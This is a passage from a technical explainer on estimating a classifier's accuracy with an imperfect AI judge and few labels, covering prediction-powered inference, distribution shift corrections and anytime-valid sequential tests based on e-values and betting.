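LURE uses predictions to choose examples but not to correct the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds the correction. It adjusts each true loss by subtracting λ times the difference between the judge's guess of that loss and the average guess over the pool. These differences average zero over the pool, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and λ = 0 gives LURE. The best examples to label are now those with a large remaining loss after the subtraction,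 so the sampling rule uses the surrogate's estimate of the remaining loss. A small share of uniform sampling keeps every example's selection probability above zero.

They ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels on four regression datasets and two image-classification datasets. Their method generally had a lower median error than LURE and random sampling, except on one image dataset, where full weight did about as well as random sampling. LURE did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Replacing either their way of choosing examples or their correction with its simpler counterpart raised the error. The 90% intervals reached their stated coverage for the loss on the pool.

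*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes an alternative that uses the surrogate's predictions for the whole pool with no correction. This estimator sometimes had the lowest error at very small budgets in experiments by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, but it is biased and does not support a valid test without further assumptions.

### How targeting goes wrong

Everything above assumes that the auditor knows roughly where the judge fails. Suppose she believes it errs on 0.01% of ordinary mail when the true rate is 1%. The table shows how this mistake affects her 400 labels.

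| Labelling rule | Ordinary mail | Newsletters | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 320 | 80 | 1.09 points | 760 |
| Best targeting | 190 | 210 | 0.85 points | 1,250 |
| Targeting with the wrong belief | 33 | 367 | 1.47 points | 420 |
| Half wrong belief, half uniform | 177 | 223 | 0.85 points | 1,250 |

The wrong belief removes nearly all the benefit of the judge. The estimate is still unbiased, but each judge error found in ordinary mail moves it by 2.4 points, because the message had such a small probability of being labelled. About 72% of the time no such errors are found, and the auditor then calculates a standard error of about half a point, a third of the true one. Even the best rule has a milder version of this problem, since its 190 labels on ordinary mail have a 15% chance of containing no judge errors, against 4% for uniform labelling.

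Mixing in uniform labelling limits how much a poorly chosen π can increase the variance. If half of the budget is allocated uniformly, every example's labelling probability is at least half the uniform one, so the part of the variance that depends on π is at most twice its value under uniform labelling. In this example the mixture happens to be almost as good as the best rule.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose the mixture of targeted and uniform labelling. They label an initial batch in full, estimate the judge's errors from it, and pick the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. To guard against a poor estimate of the judge's errors, they minimise the worst variance over a range of possible mistakes in that estimate. When GPT-4o, a language model, rated its own confidence in annotating political bias, politeness and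 misinformation, plain targeting often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The mixture was essentially never worse than uniform or targeted labelling alone. The method's guarantee holds in large samples, and its results are sensitive to how wide a range of mistakes the user allows.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness on the 19 question-answering systems described earlier. Instead of dividing the labels equally among the ten score strata, they tried allocating them by the judge's stated uncertainty. This lowered the squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it for one system by 71.7%. In that system's top stratum, the judge was almost certain that every answer had support, but people found support for only 77% of them. The method had cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. Across all their datasets, making the judge's probabilities more extreme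 raised the error in 26 of 27 cases.

Spending some labels on a pilot to find where the judge fails can bias the result. If a stratum's pilot labels happen to agree with one another, the stratum seems to need few further labels, so an unrepresentative pilot can dominate its average. When Liu and colleagues chose the remaining labels this way and pooled them with the pilot, the bias reached 1.83 points, and nominal 95% intervals had coverage between 75% and 91%. On all 19 systems, an unbiased way of combining the two batches had a higher squared error than one round of labelling with equal shares for each stratum. Liu and colleagues also adapted the method of Li and colleagues to this task. It did better than uniform labelling within the same procedure for 18 systems, but better than equal shares in score strata for only four. An auditor without good evidence about where her judge fails should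 therefore start with strata and equal shares.

Labels that someone picked by hand are harder to use, because there is no known π to divide by. The auditor might try to estimate π afterwards, but if the labelled messages came from user complaints, for example, their selection depended on whether the filter was wrong. ξ and Z are then related even among messages that look alike, and the proof of unbiasedness fails. The same happens if labellers skip the messages they find difficult. If she has a record of which messages in the pool drew complaints, she can still use it by labelling all of those messages, with π = 1, and drawing the rest of her labels at random from the others.

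## When labelled and unlabelled data come from different distributions

An auditor who sets each message's probability of being labelled knows how her labelled messages differ from the rest. Often she doesn't control those probabilities. Her 400 labels may date from last spring or come from a single office, while the 40,000 unlabelled messages arrived this week and she wants to know this week's accuracy. The rectifier then measures the judge's error in one population, and she uses it to correct the judge's verdicts in another.

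### The condition for a valid correction

Write L for the labelled population and U for the population behind the pool, so that the target is θ_U. At full weight, the expected value of the estimate is

E_U[Ẑ] + E_L[Z − Ẑ] = θ_U + (E_L[Z − Ẑ] − E_U[Z − Ẑ]).

The estimate is therefore right on average exactly when the bracket is zero, meaning that the judge's average error is the same in both populations. Lee and colleagues list this as the assumption behind the prediction-powered estimator. The filter's accuracy may differ between the populations, and the judge may make different mistakes in each, as long as its average error is the same. The auditor cannot check this assumption from her data, because E_U[Z − Ẑ] depends on labels from the pool.

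If the weight λ is not 1, the average of Z − λẐ, rather than of Z − Ẑ, must match across the two distributions. Suppose the filter's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and the judge's pass rate also falls by 20 points. With a weight of 1, the estimate settles at the correct 70%. With the tuned weight of 0.72, it reflects only 72% of the fall and settles at 75.6%.

In practice the pass rate rarely falls by the same amount as the accuracy. Suppose the judge in the running example still passes 97% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones, but the filter is right on 90% of the labelled population and only 70% of the pool. The judge then passes 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 73.9% of the pool, against 89.3% of the labelled population. The table gives the typical results.

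| Estimate | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 90.0% | 87.1% to 92.9% |
| Full weight | 74.6% | 72.4% to 76.8% |
| Tuned weight | 78.9% | 77.0% to 80.9% |
| True accuracy on the pool | 70.0% | |

Both prediction-powered estimates improve on the labels alone, but neither interval contains the truth, and the narrower one is further away. When the judge's two error rates stay fixed, the bias is

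(θ_L − θ_U) × (1 − λ(q₀ + q₁ − 1)),

where q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Tuning makes the bias worse here because it picks λ to reduce the variance, and a smaller λ leaves the estimate closer to the old accuracy.

A smaller change can be more harmful, since the auditor may not notice it. If accuracy on the pool is 86%, the filter should fail the 87% requirement. The tuned test would approve it about 20% of the time, and the full-weight test about 4%. A test with no bias and the same standard error as the tuned one would approve it less than 1% of the time.

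### Three ways for the populations to differ

Statisticians sort these changes by what stays fixed. Let x again stand for everything the auditor knows about a message before labelling it.

Under covariate shift, the mix of messages changes, but the filter's accuracy and the judge's net error on each kind of message stay the same. The judge's average error over all messages therefore changes only if its net error differs between kinds. A judge whose errors cancel within every kind of message would meet the condition at full weight under any covariate shift.

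Label shift means that the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of the features given the outcome stays the same. In the earlier example of messages with links, the outcome was whether a message was spam. In an audit with a judge, the outcome is Z and the feature is Ẑ, so the filter's accuracy changes and the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. The table above shows this case. Under label shift, the average of Z − Ẑ is θ(1 − q₁) − (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), which depends on θ for any imperfect judge. For the running judge, this average is +0.7 points at 90% accuracy and −3.9 points at 70%, and the 4.6-point difference is the bias at full weight.

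Under concept shift, the probability of each label given the input changes, but the distribution of inputs does not. If recipients start to regard newsletters as spam, the distributions of messages and of the judge's verdicts stay the same, so the judge's average error changes by as much as the classifier's accuracy does.

Real changes can combine all three kinds of shift. The usual corrections for covariate shift and label shift each depend on a different quantity staying fixed, and neither works for concept shift.

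### Label shift: inverting the judge's error rates

If the judge's error rates carry over, the auditor can work backwards from the pass rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction does this. On the pool it gives

(0.739 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.539/0.77 = 70%,

which is the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for this reason. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, held the pool's accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Only this correction stayed unbiased throughout. By the bias formula above, the full-weight estimate would have been off by up to 10 points.

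Fiedler shows that the correction is exactly a prediction-powered estimate with weight λ = 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), when both rates are estimated from the same labelled sample. For the judge in the running example, that weight is 1.30, while the weight that minimises the variance is 0.72. The correction protects against shift, but when there is none, it raises the auditor's standard error from 1.00 to about 1.35 points.

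With the shift, the standard error is larger still. At 70% accuracy on the pool it is about 2.6 points, and nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the specificity, which rests on only 40 wrong decisions. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing how many labelled examples of each outcome to collect. A small pilot, for instance ten examples of each outcome, gives rough error rates, and the best ratio of wrong to right decisions is then approximately

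(1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)),

where p is the pass rate on the pool. Here the ratio is about 0.9. With 200 examples of each outcome, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points. The auditor may enrich her sample with wrong decisions in this way because the method uses only the judge's error rates within each outcome. She must not do it by picking messages that the judge failed, since that would change the rates themselves.

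Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to any number of categories, in four steps:

1. From the labelled data, tabulate how often the judge predicts category j when the true category is l. This table is the confusion matrix.
2. From the pool, compute how often the judge predicts each category.
3. The predicted frequencies equal the confusion matrix multiplied by the true frequencies, so multiply them by the inverse of the matrix to recover the true frequencies.
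4. Put a margin around the answer. The margin adds the largest plausible error in any entry of the matrix, from exact binomial limits, to an allowance for the finite pool.

With two categories, the first three steps amount to the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method works best with many labels in every category. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it with 421,238 labelled images from 2013 to count plankton in images that an underwater camera took in 2014. Their interval contained the true count, while imputation missed it. With the auditor's 400 labels, the margin would be about 21 points either side, almost all of it from the 40 wrong decisions. With two categories, any error in the rates is also divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1 in the estimate. The published margin omits this division, so it can be too narrow when the judge is weak.

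Small counts can also produce impossible point estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026) tried the correction on a film catalogue with only three labelled examples of one outcome. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

The other weakness is the assumption itself. Suppose the judge passes 30% of the wrong decisions in the pool instead of 20%. Its pass rate is then 76.9%, and the old rates turn this into 73.9%, almost four points too high. In general, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the pool differ from the assumed values by Δq₁ and Δq₀, Fiedler's formula gives a bias of

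(θ_U Δq₁ − (1 − θ_U) Δq₀)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

with the assumed rates in the denominator. For the weak judge, which passes 90% of right decisions and 50% of wrong ones, the same ten-point change would cause a bias of 7.5 points.

On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, recognised 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with the rates measured on Qwen gave an estimated accuracy of 24.4%, with an interval from 0% to 44.4%. The true accuracy was 76.6%, and the uncorrected verdicts gave a closer estimate of 69.9%. A prediction-powered estimate that used labels for Gemma's own answers was 80.7%, and its interval contained the true accuracy.

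Checking the rates first is not a complete safeguard, because with a few hundred labels a harmful difference in error rates can easily look like noise. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference between the two models in q₀ + q₁ − 1 included zero, yet borrowing Qwen's rates still moved Gemma's estimate to 66.8%, against a true 73.8%. Many users assume constant rates at a much larger scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from 164 labelled pairs, applies them to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption that these rates stay constant as a limitation.

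### Covariate shift: reweighting the labelled data

When the mix of messages has changed, the auditor can make her labelled sample resemble the pool by counting some messages more than others. The right weight is the density ratio,

w(x) = (frequency of x in the pool)/(frequency of x in the labelled population).

Under covariate shift, the average of w(x) × (Z − Ẑ) over the labelled population equals the average of Z − Ẑ over the pool. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) calls this the change-of-measure identity. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to repair the rectifier. The estimate becomes

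(mean of Ẑ on the pool) + (mean of w(x) × (Z − Ẑ) on the labelled sample),

and the confidence set comes from the same recipe as before, with the weighted rectifier in place of the plain one.

In the earlier split of the mail, ordinary messages make up 80% of the labelled population, and newsletters and promotions make up 20%. Suppose the filter is right on 95% of ordinary mail and 70% of newsletters. The judge's errors cancel on ordinary mail, but it passes only 66.5% of newsletters, so it understates accuracy there by 3.5 points. These figures are consistent with the judge's overall rates in the running example. In the pool, newsletters have grown to 60%, and the filter's accuracy has fallen to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80%.

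The density ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a newsletter and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for an ordinary message. The weighted rectifier is 0.2 × 3 × 3.5 = 2.1 points. Adding it to the 77.9% of the pool that the judge passes gives 80%. The next table compares the estimates. Its weighted rows divide by the sum of the weights, a common refinement.

| Estimate | Value on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, unweighted | 90.0% | 1.5 points |
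| Full weight, unweighted | 78.6% | 1.1 points |
| Tuned, unweighted | 81.8% | 1.0 points |
| Labels alone, weighted | 80.0% | 3.2 points |
| Full weight, weighted | 80.0% | 3.0 points |
| Tuned, weighted | 80.0% | 2.6 points |

Weighting removes the bias but more than doubles the standard error. Most of the information now comes from the 80 labelled newsletters, and the judge errs on 19.5% of those. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of labels as n divided by the average of w². That gives 200 labels here, before any gain from the judge.

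Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Californian census data, estimating how income changes with age. They drew the unlabelled sample with a weight of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so they knew the density ratio exactly. They needed 177 labels to reject their null hypothesis when they used predictions, and 282 when they didn't.

Reweighting increases the standard error much less when it applies to the large sample. Suppose the 400 labels are new and only the pool is old. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers this case and allows pools from several sources. It weights the predictions in each pool and leaves the rectifier unweighted, because the labelled sample already comes from the target population. With the same weights of 3 and 0.5, a pool of 40,000 verdicts would be about as informative as 20,000 from the target population, and the standard error would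 barely change. An auditor who can collect only one new sample should therefore make it the labelled one.

### When she has to estimate the weights

Outside designed experiments the density ratio is usually unknown. A common way to estimate it, which *KMM-CP* (2026) describes, is to train a second classifier to tell the two samples apart. If η(x) is its probability that a message comes from the pool, then

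w(x) = (n/N) × η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

In the example, the two samples together hold 80 labelled newsletters and 24,000 newsletters from the pool, so η is 99.67%, the odds are 300 to 1, and w is 300/100 = 3. The weight is sensitive to the classifier's calibration, since an output of 99.5% would give a weight of about 2. *KMM-CP* instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly so that the averages of many functions of x agree in the two samples.

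Besides any gain in precision, prediction-powered estimates with a good judge are less affected by errors in the weights. Suppose the auditor wrongly uses a weight of 2 for newsletters and 0.75 for ordinary mail. The weighted labels alone would then give 85%, five points too high. The full-weight estimate would be 79.3%, only 0.7 points too low, because it takes the new mix of messages from the pool itself and uses the weights only to correct for the judge's errors. The tuned estimate would be about 81.8%, because it relies partly on the weighted labels.

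Samples that barely overlap cause a more serious problem. Suppose newsletters made up only 1% of the labelled population. Each of the four or so that she labelled would have a weight of 60, so a single judge error on one of them would move the estimate by 15 points. About 46% of the time, the sample would contain no such error, and she would report roughly 77.9% with a standard error of about 0.3 points, when the true value is 80%. If the labelled population contained no newsletters at all, the density ratio would not exist, and she could not detect the judge's error on them from her data.

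Existing theory is of limited use here. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of it assumes either that the density ratio has an upper limit or that the user knows the ratio exactly. The auditor can clip large weights to impose a limit herself, but this introduces some bias. With a cap of 10, the weighted labels alone would give 90%, closer than the 94.75% from ignoring the shift but still ten points too high. The full-weight estimate would be 78.6%. It would be better still to buy labels for newsletters.

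### Labels as missing data

Reweighting belongs to an older theory of missing data, in which every message has an outcome but the auditor observes only some of the outcomes. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, use this theory to handle covariate shift. As in the previous section, ξ is 1 if a message has a label and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance of a label. They assume that the messages are independent, that ξ does not depend on Z once x is known (covariate shift), and that π(x) is bounded away from 0 and 1 (overlap).

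An auditor in this position could be asking about three different populations, and each has its own weights:

| Target | Weight on each labelled message | Weight on each verdict, over all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled and unlabelled messages together | 1/π(x) | 1 |
| Unlabelled messages only | (1 − π(x))/π(x) | 1 − π(x) |
| Labelled messages only | 1 | π(x) |

The estimate has the same form in each case. Let A be the weighted average over labelled messages and B the weighted average over all messages. Then

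θ̂ = A(Z) + λ × (B(Ẑ) − A(Ẑ)).

Zou and colleagues illustrate the choice with a social media company that labels comments only from selected accounts. The company might want to estimate the share of problematic comments on the whole platform, among unlabelled comments, or among labelled ones. It could estimate the last share from the labels alone, but using the unlabelled comments as well makes the estimate more precise. The auditor's question about this week's mail corresponds to the middle row. The weights in that row are the inverse odds of being labelled, which are proportional to the density ratio and equal 50 for ordinary mail and 300 for newsletters.

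For each target, Zou and colleagues derive the λ that minimises the variance. When the target is all messages, it is

λ = Cov((ξ/π)(Z − θ), (ξ/π − 1)(Ẑ − μ))/Var((ξ/π − 1)(Ẑ − μ)),

where μ is the average verdict. With this weight, the variance in large samples is never higher than that of the weighted labels alone. The estimator that Zrnic and Candès use for active inference has λ fixed at 1, and Zou and colleagues point out that it has no such guarantee.

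They also ask whether a better estimator exists. Semiparametric efficiency theory gives the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. For accuracy without a shift, that bound is

[Var(Z) − Var(E[Z | x])/(1 + r)]/n.

Prediction-powered estimates reach it only if the prediction matches E[Z | x], the true chance that the filter is right on each message, up to a linear rescaling that λ can correct for. Zou and colleagues consider such a match unrealistic. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that tuned estimates with yes-or-no verdicts are efficient when only the verdict is known, but an auditor who also knows the type of mail can do better. In the newsletter example without a shift, the best estimator would make 400 labels as informative as about 965, compared with 895 for the tuned estimate.

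The auditor has to estimate E[Z | x] well to reach the bound, which is difficult with few labels. Zou and colleagues therefore argue for the simpler method. They suspect that it does at least as well when labels are scarce, but leave the small-sample comparison to future work.

Their theory also covers an unknown π(x), for example when people in richer areas are more likely to have a medical diagnosis on record. The auditor can estimate π(x) from the data if the estimate converges quickly enough, as it does with a correctly specified logistic regression. The error in this estimate adds a term to the variance formula, which can lower the variance. In the newsletter example, weighting by the actual share of newsletters among the 400 labels, instead of the known 20%, cuts the standard error of the estimate from weighted labels alone from 3.2 points to 3.1. The method does not help if labelling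 depended on the outcome in ways that x does not capture.

### Error rates and the area under the curve

Accuracy counts missed spam and wrongly flagged legitimate mail together, but an auditor may want to measure them separately. The filter's true positive rate is the share of spam it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail it flags. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random spam message gets a higher spam score than a random legitimate one. None of these is a simple average over all messages, so the original formula does not apply directly.

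Zou and colleagues handle them by computing the whole metric three times. Here the judge predicts whether a message is spam instead of whether the filter is right. For the true positive rate, the auditor first computes the share of spam that the filter flagged, using the true labels. She repeats the calculation on the labelled messages with the judge's predictions as labels, and then on all messages with the predictions. She subtracts the second result from the third, multiplies by λ, and adds the first. Under covariate shift, each calculation uses the weights in the table above.

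In simulations with 50,000 observations and labelling probabilities between 20% and 80%, the intervals' coverage was close to the nominal level. Using even random noise as the predictor reduced the variance of the estimated true and false positive rates, though not of the mean or the AUC. A constant prediction shows why, because it makes the judge's version of the true positive rate equal to the share of all messages flagged, which can be estimated precisely from the pool. The estimate can then correct for a labelled sample that happens to contain too many flagged messages.

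They also used a wine's density to tell red wines from white. Wines of ordinary quality had a 20% chance of being labelled, and better ones had a 30% chance. The predictor was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.996.

| Metric | Standard error, weighted labels alone | With predictions | With every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.0260 | 0.0124 | 0.0121 |
| False positive rate | 0.0111 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
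| AUC | 0.0153 | 0.0082 | 0.0069 |

The gains are equivalent to having 3.5 to 4.4 times as many labels. They show what is possible with an excellent predictor, a mild shift and known labelling probabilities.

A classifier's own scores can serve as the predictions for all three metrics, so the auditor may not need a separate judge. This does not work for the mean squared error of numerical predictions, because a model used as its own judge would predict an error of zero everywhere, and the correction would vanish.

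### Telling the shifts apart

Each remedy gives a wrong answer when the auditor applies it to the wrong shift. The table adds a concept shift to the two earlier examples, in which the mail and the verdicts are the same as in the labelled population, but recipients now agree with the filter on only 20% of newsletters, so accuracy falls to 80%.

| Estimate | Label shift (truth 70%) | Covariate shift (truth 80%) | Concept shift (truth 80%) |
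|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Full weight | 74.6% | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| Tuned weight | 78.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70.0% | 75.2% | 90.0% |
| Density ratio by mail type, full weight | 74.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Under the covariate shift, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than making no adjustment for the shift, because the judge's error rates differ on newsletters.

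The unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation for the shift. In the covariate-shift example, the judge passes 77.9% of the pool. If label shift alone were the cause, accuracy would be 75.2% and newsletters would make up about 27% of the pool. They make up 60%, so label shift cannot be the whole explanation. Covariate shift is harder to rule out. Even if the new mix of mail types does not account for the judge's pass rate, the mail may have changed in a finer way that two categories cannot capture.

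Some combinations of shifts can also be corrected for. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows a few features and the outcome to change together, as long as the remaining features keep their distribution given those. For the auditor, this could mean that the mail type and the filter's accuracy may both change, but the judge's error rates within each type must stay the same. She can then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to ordinary mail and newsletters, and combine the results by their shares of the pool. This gives the right answer in the first two columns of the table. Its weaker assumptions come with a much larger standard error in the covariate-shift example, about 4.7 points against 2.6 for the tuned density-ratio estimate.

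### Why concept shift needs fresh labels

In the last column of the table, every method returns 90%, because the pool looks the same as it would if nothing had changed. This is the earlier problem of two worlds with the same inputs, and the old labels do not solve it. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example in which no amount of labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one is enough to tell which of two explanations is correct.

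The remedy is to label a random sample of the current messages. Even 100 labels would be enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. The standard error of the new accuracy estimate would be 4.0 points with the labels alone. Adding the judge with a tuned weight would reduce it to about 3.2 points, if recipients changed their minds about newsletters regardless of the judge's verdict. The auditor should compute the rectifier from the new labels only, because pooling them with the 400 old ones would average two different errors and give most of the weight to the old one.

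The auditor can still use the old labels to train or adapt a judge. As long as the judge has not seen the fresh labels, it meets the original conditions, however outdated its training data are. If people's standards have changed a great deal, the judge will be less accurate and the interval wider, but the interval will still be valid.

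## Testing while the data arrive

Fresh labels rarely come all at once. If people check a few randomly chosen messages every day, the auditor can look at the filter's record every morning and act as soon as it looks bad. But the guarantees of the tests and intervals described so far hold only if she fixes the number of labels in advance and looks once.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

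Suppose the filter's accuracy is exactly 87%, so she should not approve it. A one-sided 5% test after 400 labels wrongly approves it about 5% of the time. If she also tests after 200 labels, and approves the filter if either test passes, the chance of a wrong approval rises to about 8%. The extra test adds less than 5 points because its 200 labels are also among the 400 used in the later test. Each further test would raise the chance again.

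Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a school reading app that has no effect. A single test with 1,000 pupils in each group wrongly found an effect in 5.1% of trials. They then tested after every 10 pupils per group and stopped at the first p-value below 5%. This rule had found an effect in 19.5% of trials by the 10th test and in 37.6% by the 100th.

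If a test with a fixed cutoff is repeated as labels arrive, its false-alarm rate can approach 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln t), where t is the number of labels. This quantity grows very slowly (it is 2.3 at a million labels) but without limit, so the gap eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed cutoff. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on the online experiments known as A/B tests, notes that stopping at the first p-value below a fixed level can therefore bring the false-alarm rate to 100%. In its simulations, even a policy that used an estimate of the test's power had a false-alarm rate more than twice the nominal rate by 10,000 observations.

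The auditor could divide her 5% among the looks, but she would have to know the number of looks in advance, and much of the 5% would go unused. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that such a correction is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between the tests. Clinical trials use group-sequential designs, which account for the dependence. With one look halfway through, for example, the threshold for p might be about 0.005 at that look and about 0.048 at the end. The error guarantee of these designs holds only if the looks follow the plan. An auditor who looks every morning, and may carry on for a month or a year, needs an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often she looks and whenever she stops.

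### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Anytime-valid tests measure evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose mean is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an e-value reaches 20 under the null is therefore at most 1 in 20.

An e-process is a running version of an e-value that the auditor updates as data arrive. Under the null hypothesis, its mean is at most 1 at every stopping time, which is any time chosen by a rule that uses only the data so far. For example, she could stop when the evidence looks strong or when the budget runs out.

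A gambler's wealth gives a picture of an e-process. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new label, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the null is true. No system of betting and no rule for leaving the table can then make the expected wealth exceed 1. Suppose the gambler decides to leave when the wealth reaches 20, or after 10,000 labels if it never does. Let p be the chance of reaching 20. Gamblers who reach it leave with at least 20 units and the others leave with at least nothing, so the expected final wealth is at least 20p. It is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/20. The argument works for any limit in place of 10,000, so the bound also holds with no limit at all:

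P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

By Ville's inequality, a test that rejects the null as soon as the wealth reaches 20 has a type-I error of at most 5%, even if the auditor checks after every label. The rejection stands even if the wealth later falls, because the 5% is a bound on the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 when the null is true. The inequality is named after Jean Ville, whose 1939 thesis put betting at the centre of the mathematics of fair games. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives a full account.

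The real error rate is usually lower than 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process produced false positives in 2.2% of trials over the same 100 looks. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation that accounts for the gap between the real rate and 5% over a finite period. Some of the gambler's one unit of expected wealth belongs to runs that have not reached 20 by the end, and some is lost if the odds are worse than fair. A run that does reach 20 may also jump past it and so hold more than 20 units.

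### A betting test of the error rate

Suppose the auditor wants an alarm if the filter's error rate is above 15%. Her null hypothesis is that the rate is at most m = 0.15. For each label, she records an error of 1 if the filter was wrong and 0 if it was right, and multiplies her wealth by

1 + b(error − m),

where the bet b is between 0 and 1/m. If the true error rate is at most m, this factor averages at most 1, so the wealth is an e-process. She raises the alarm when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

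The factor is easier to understand as a bet. She keeps a share 1 − bm of her wealth and bets the remaining share, bm, that the next decision will be wrong, at a payout of 1/m. With m = 0.15, each unit she bets returns 6.67 units if the filter is wrong and nothing if it is right, so the bet is fair when the error rate is exactly 15%.

The bet must be predictable, meaning that she chooses it before she sees the label. If she could choose it afterwards, she would bet nothing when the filter was right and everything when it was wrong. Two errors would then multiply her wealth by 44, and she would reject even a filter that errs once in a thousand messages.

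Suppose the filter's true error rate is 25%. Wealth changes by multiplication, so the typical outcome depends on the average logarithm of the factor:

0.25 × ln(1 + 0.85b) + 0.75 × ln(1 − 0.15b).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best bet,

b = (0.25 − 0.15)/(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.784,

which stakes 11.8% of her wealth each time. An error multiplies the wealth by 1.667 and a right decision multiplies it by 0.882. These are the ratios 0.25/0.15 and 0.75/0.85, so the test compares how well the two error rates predict each label. The average growth in log wealth is 0.25 × 0.511 − 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.034 per label. Reaching 20 requires log wealth of 2.996, which takes 2.996/0.0338, or roughly 89 labels.

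| Labels | Errors | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 15 | 7.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 92 | 23 | 22.5 |

A larger bet would raise her average wealth but lower her typical wealth. The maximum bet, 1/m, gives the highest average, but it bankrupts her the first time the classifier is right. If the error rate is 15%, the bet of 0.784 typically shrinks her wealth by about 3% per label.

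The figure of 89 is close to the best any valid test can do. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that, as α becomes small, the number of observations such a test needs grows at least as fast as ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish the truth from the nearest distribution in the null. For error rates of 25% and 15%, the divergence is 0.0338, the same as the growth rate of the best bet.

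In practice the average is somewhat higher, about 95 labels, because the wealth usually overshoots 20. The number of labels varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average. A fixed-sample test needs about 91 labels for 80% power at the same error rate, and by then the betting test has raised the alarm in only about 63% of runs. Patra and Jha found a larger gap. With a real effect and 200 pupils per group, their e-processes had detected the effect in 17% to 21% of trials, compared with 52% for a test planned for that sample size.

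The betting test recovers some of this loss when the filter is worse than expected. At an error rate of 35%, the wealth under the best bet reaches 20 in about 25 labels, while an auditor who planned for 91 labels would wait for all of them. The same test works for approval if the null is that accuracy is at most 87% and the factor is 1 + b(Z − 0.87). For the filter with 90% accuracy, the best bet is 0.27 and the wealth takes about 700 labels to reach 20, similar to the 720 that a fixed-sample test needs for 80% power.

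### Betting without knowing the error rate

The auditor does not know the true error rate, so she cannot calculate the best bet. The next table shows what happens if she always bets 0.784, the best bet for an error rate of 25%.

| True error rate | Best bet | Labels to reach 20 with the best bet | With a bet of 0.784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.24 | 893 | Wealth shrinks |
| 20% | 0.39 | 332 | About 1,500 |
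| 25% | 0.78 | 89 | 89 |
| 35% | 1.57 | 25 | 31 |

A poorly chosen bet never raises the type-I error above 5%, but it can leave the test with almost no power. For example, the null is false at a true rate of 18%, but an auditor who bets 0.784 will typically lose almost all their wealth.

One remedy is to split her initial unit equally among the four bets in the table and never move money between them. Her total wealth is still an e-process, and it is always at least a quarter of what she would have had by putting the whole unit on the best of the four. At an error rate of 25%, making up that factor of four takes at most 41 more labels. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and it also works over a continuous range of bets.

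She can also learn the bet from the labels. A simple estimate of the error rate is (errors so far + 1)/(labels so far + 2). She puts this into the formula for the best bet, and bets nothing when the estimate is below 15%. Since the estimate uses only past labels, the bet is predictable. At a true rate of 25%, this rule takes roughly 160 labels instead of 89. Better starting guesses reduce the number of labels needed.

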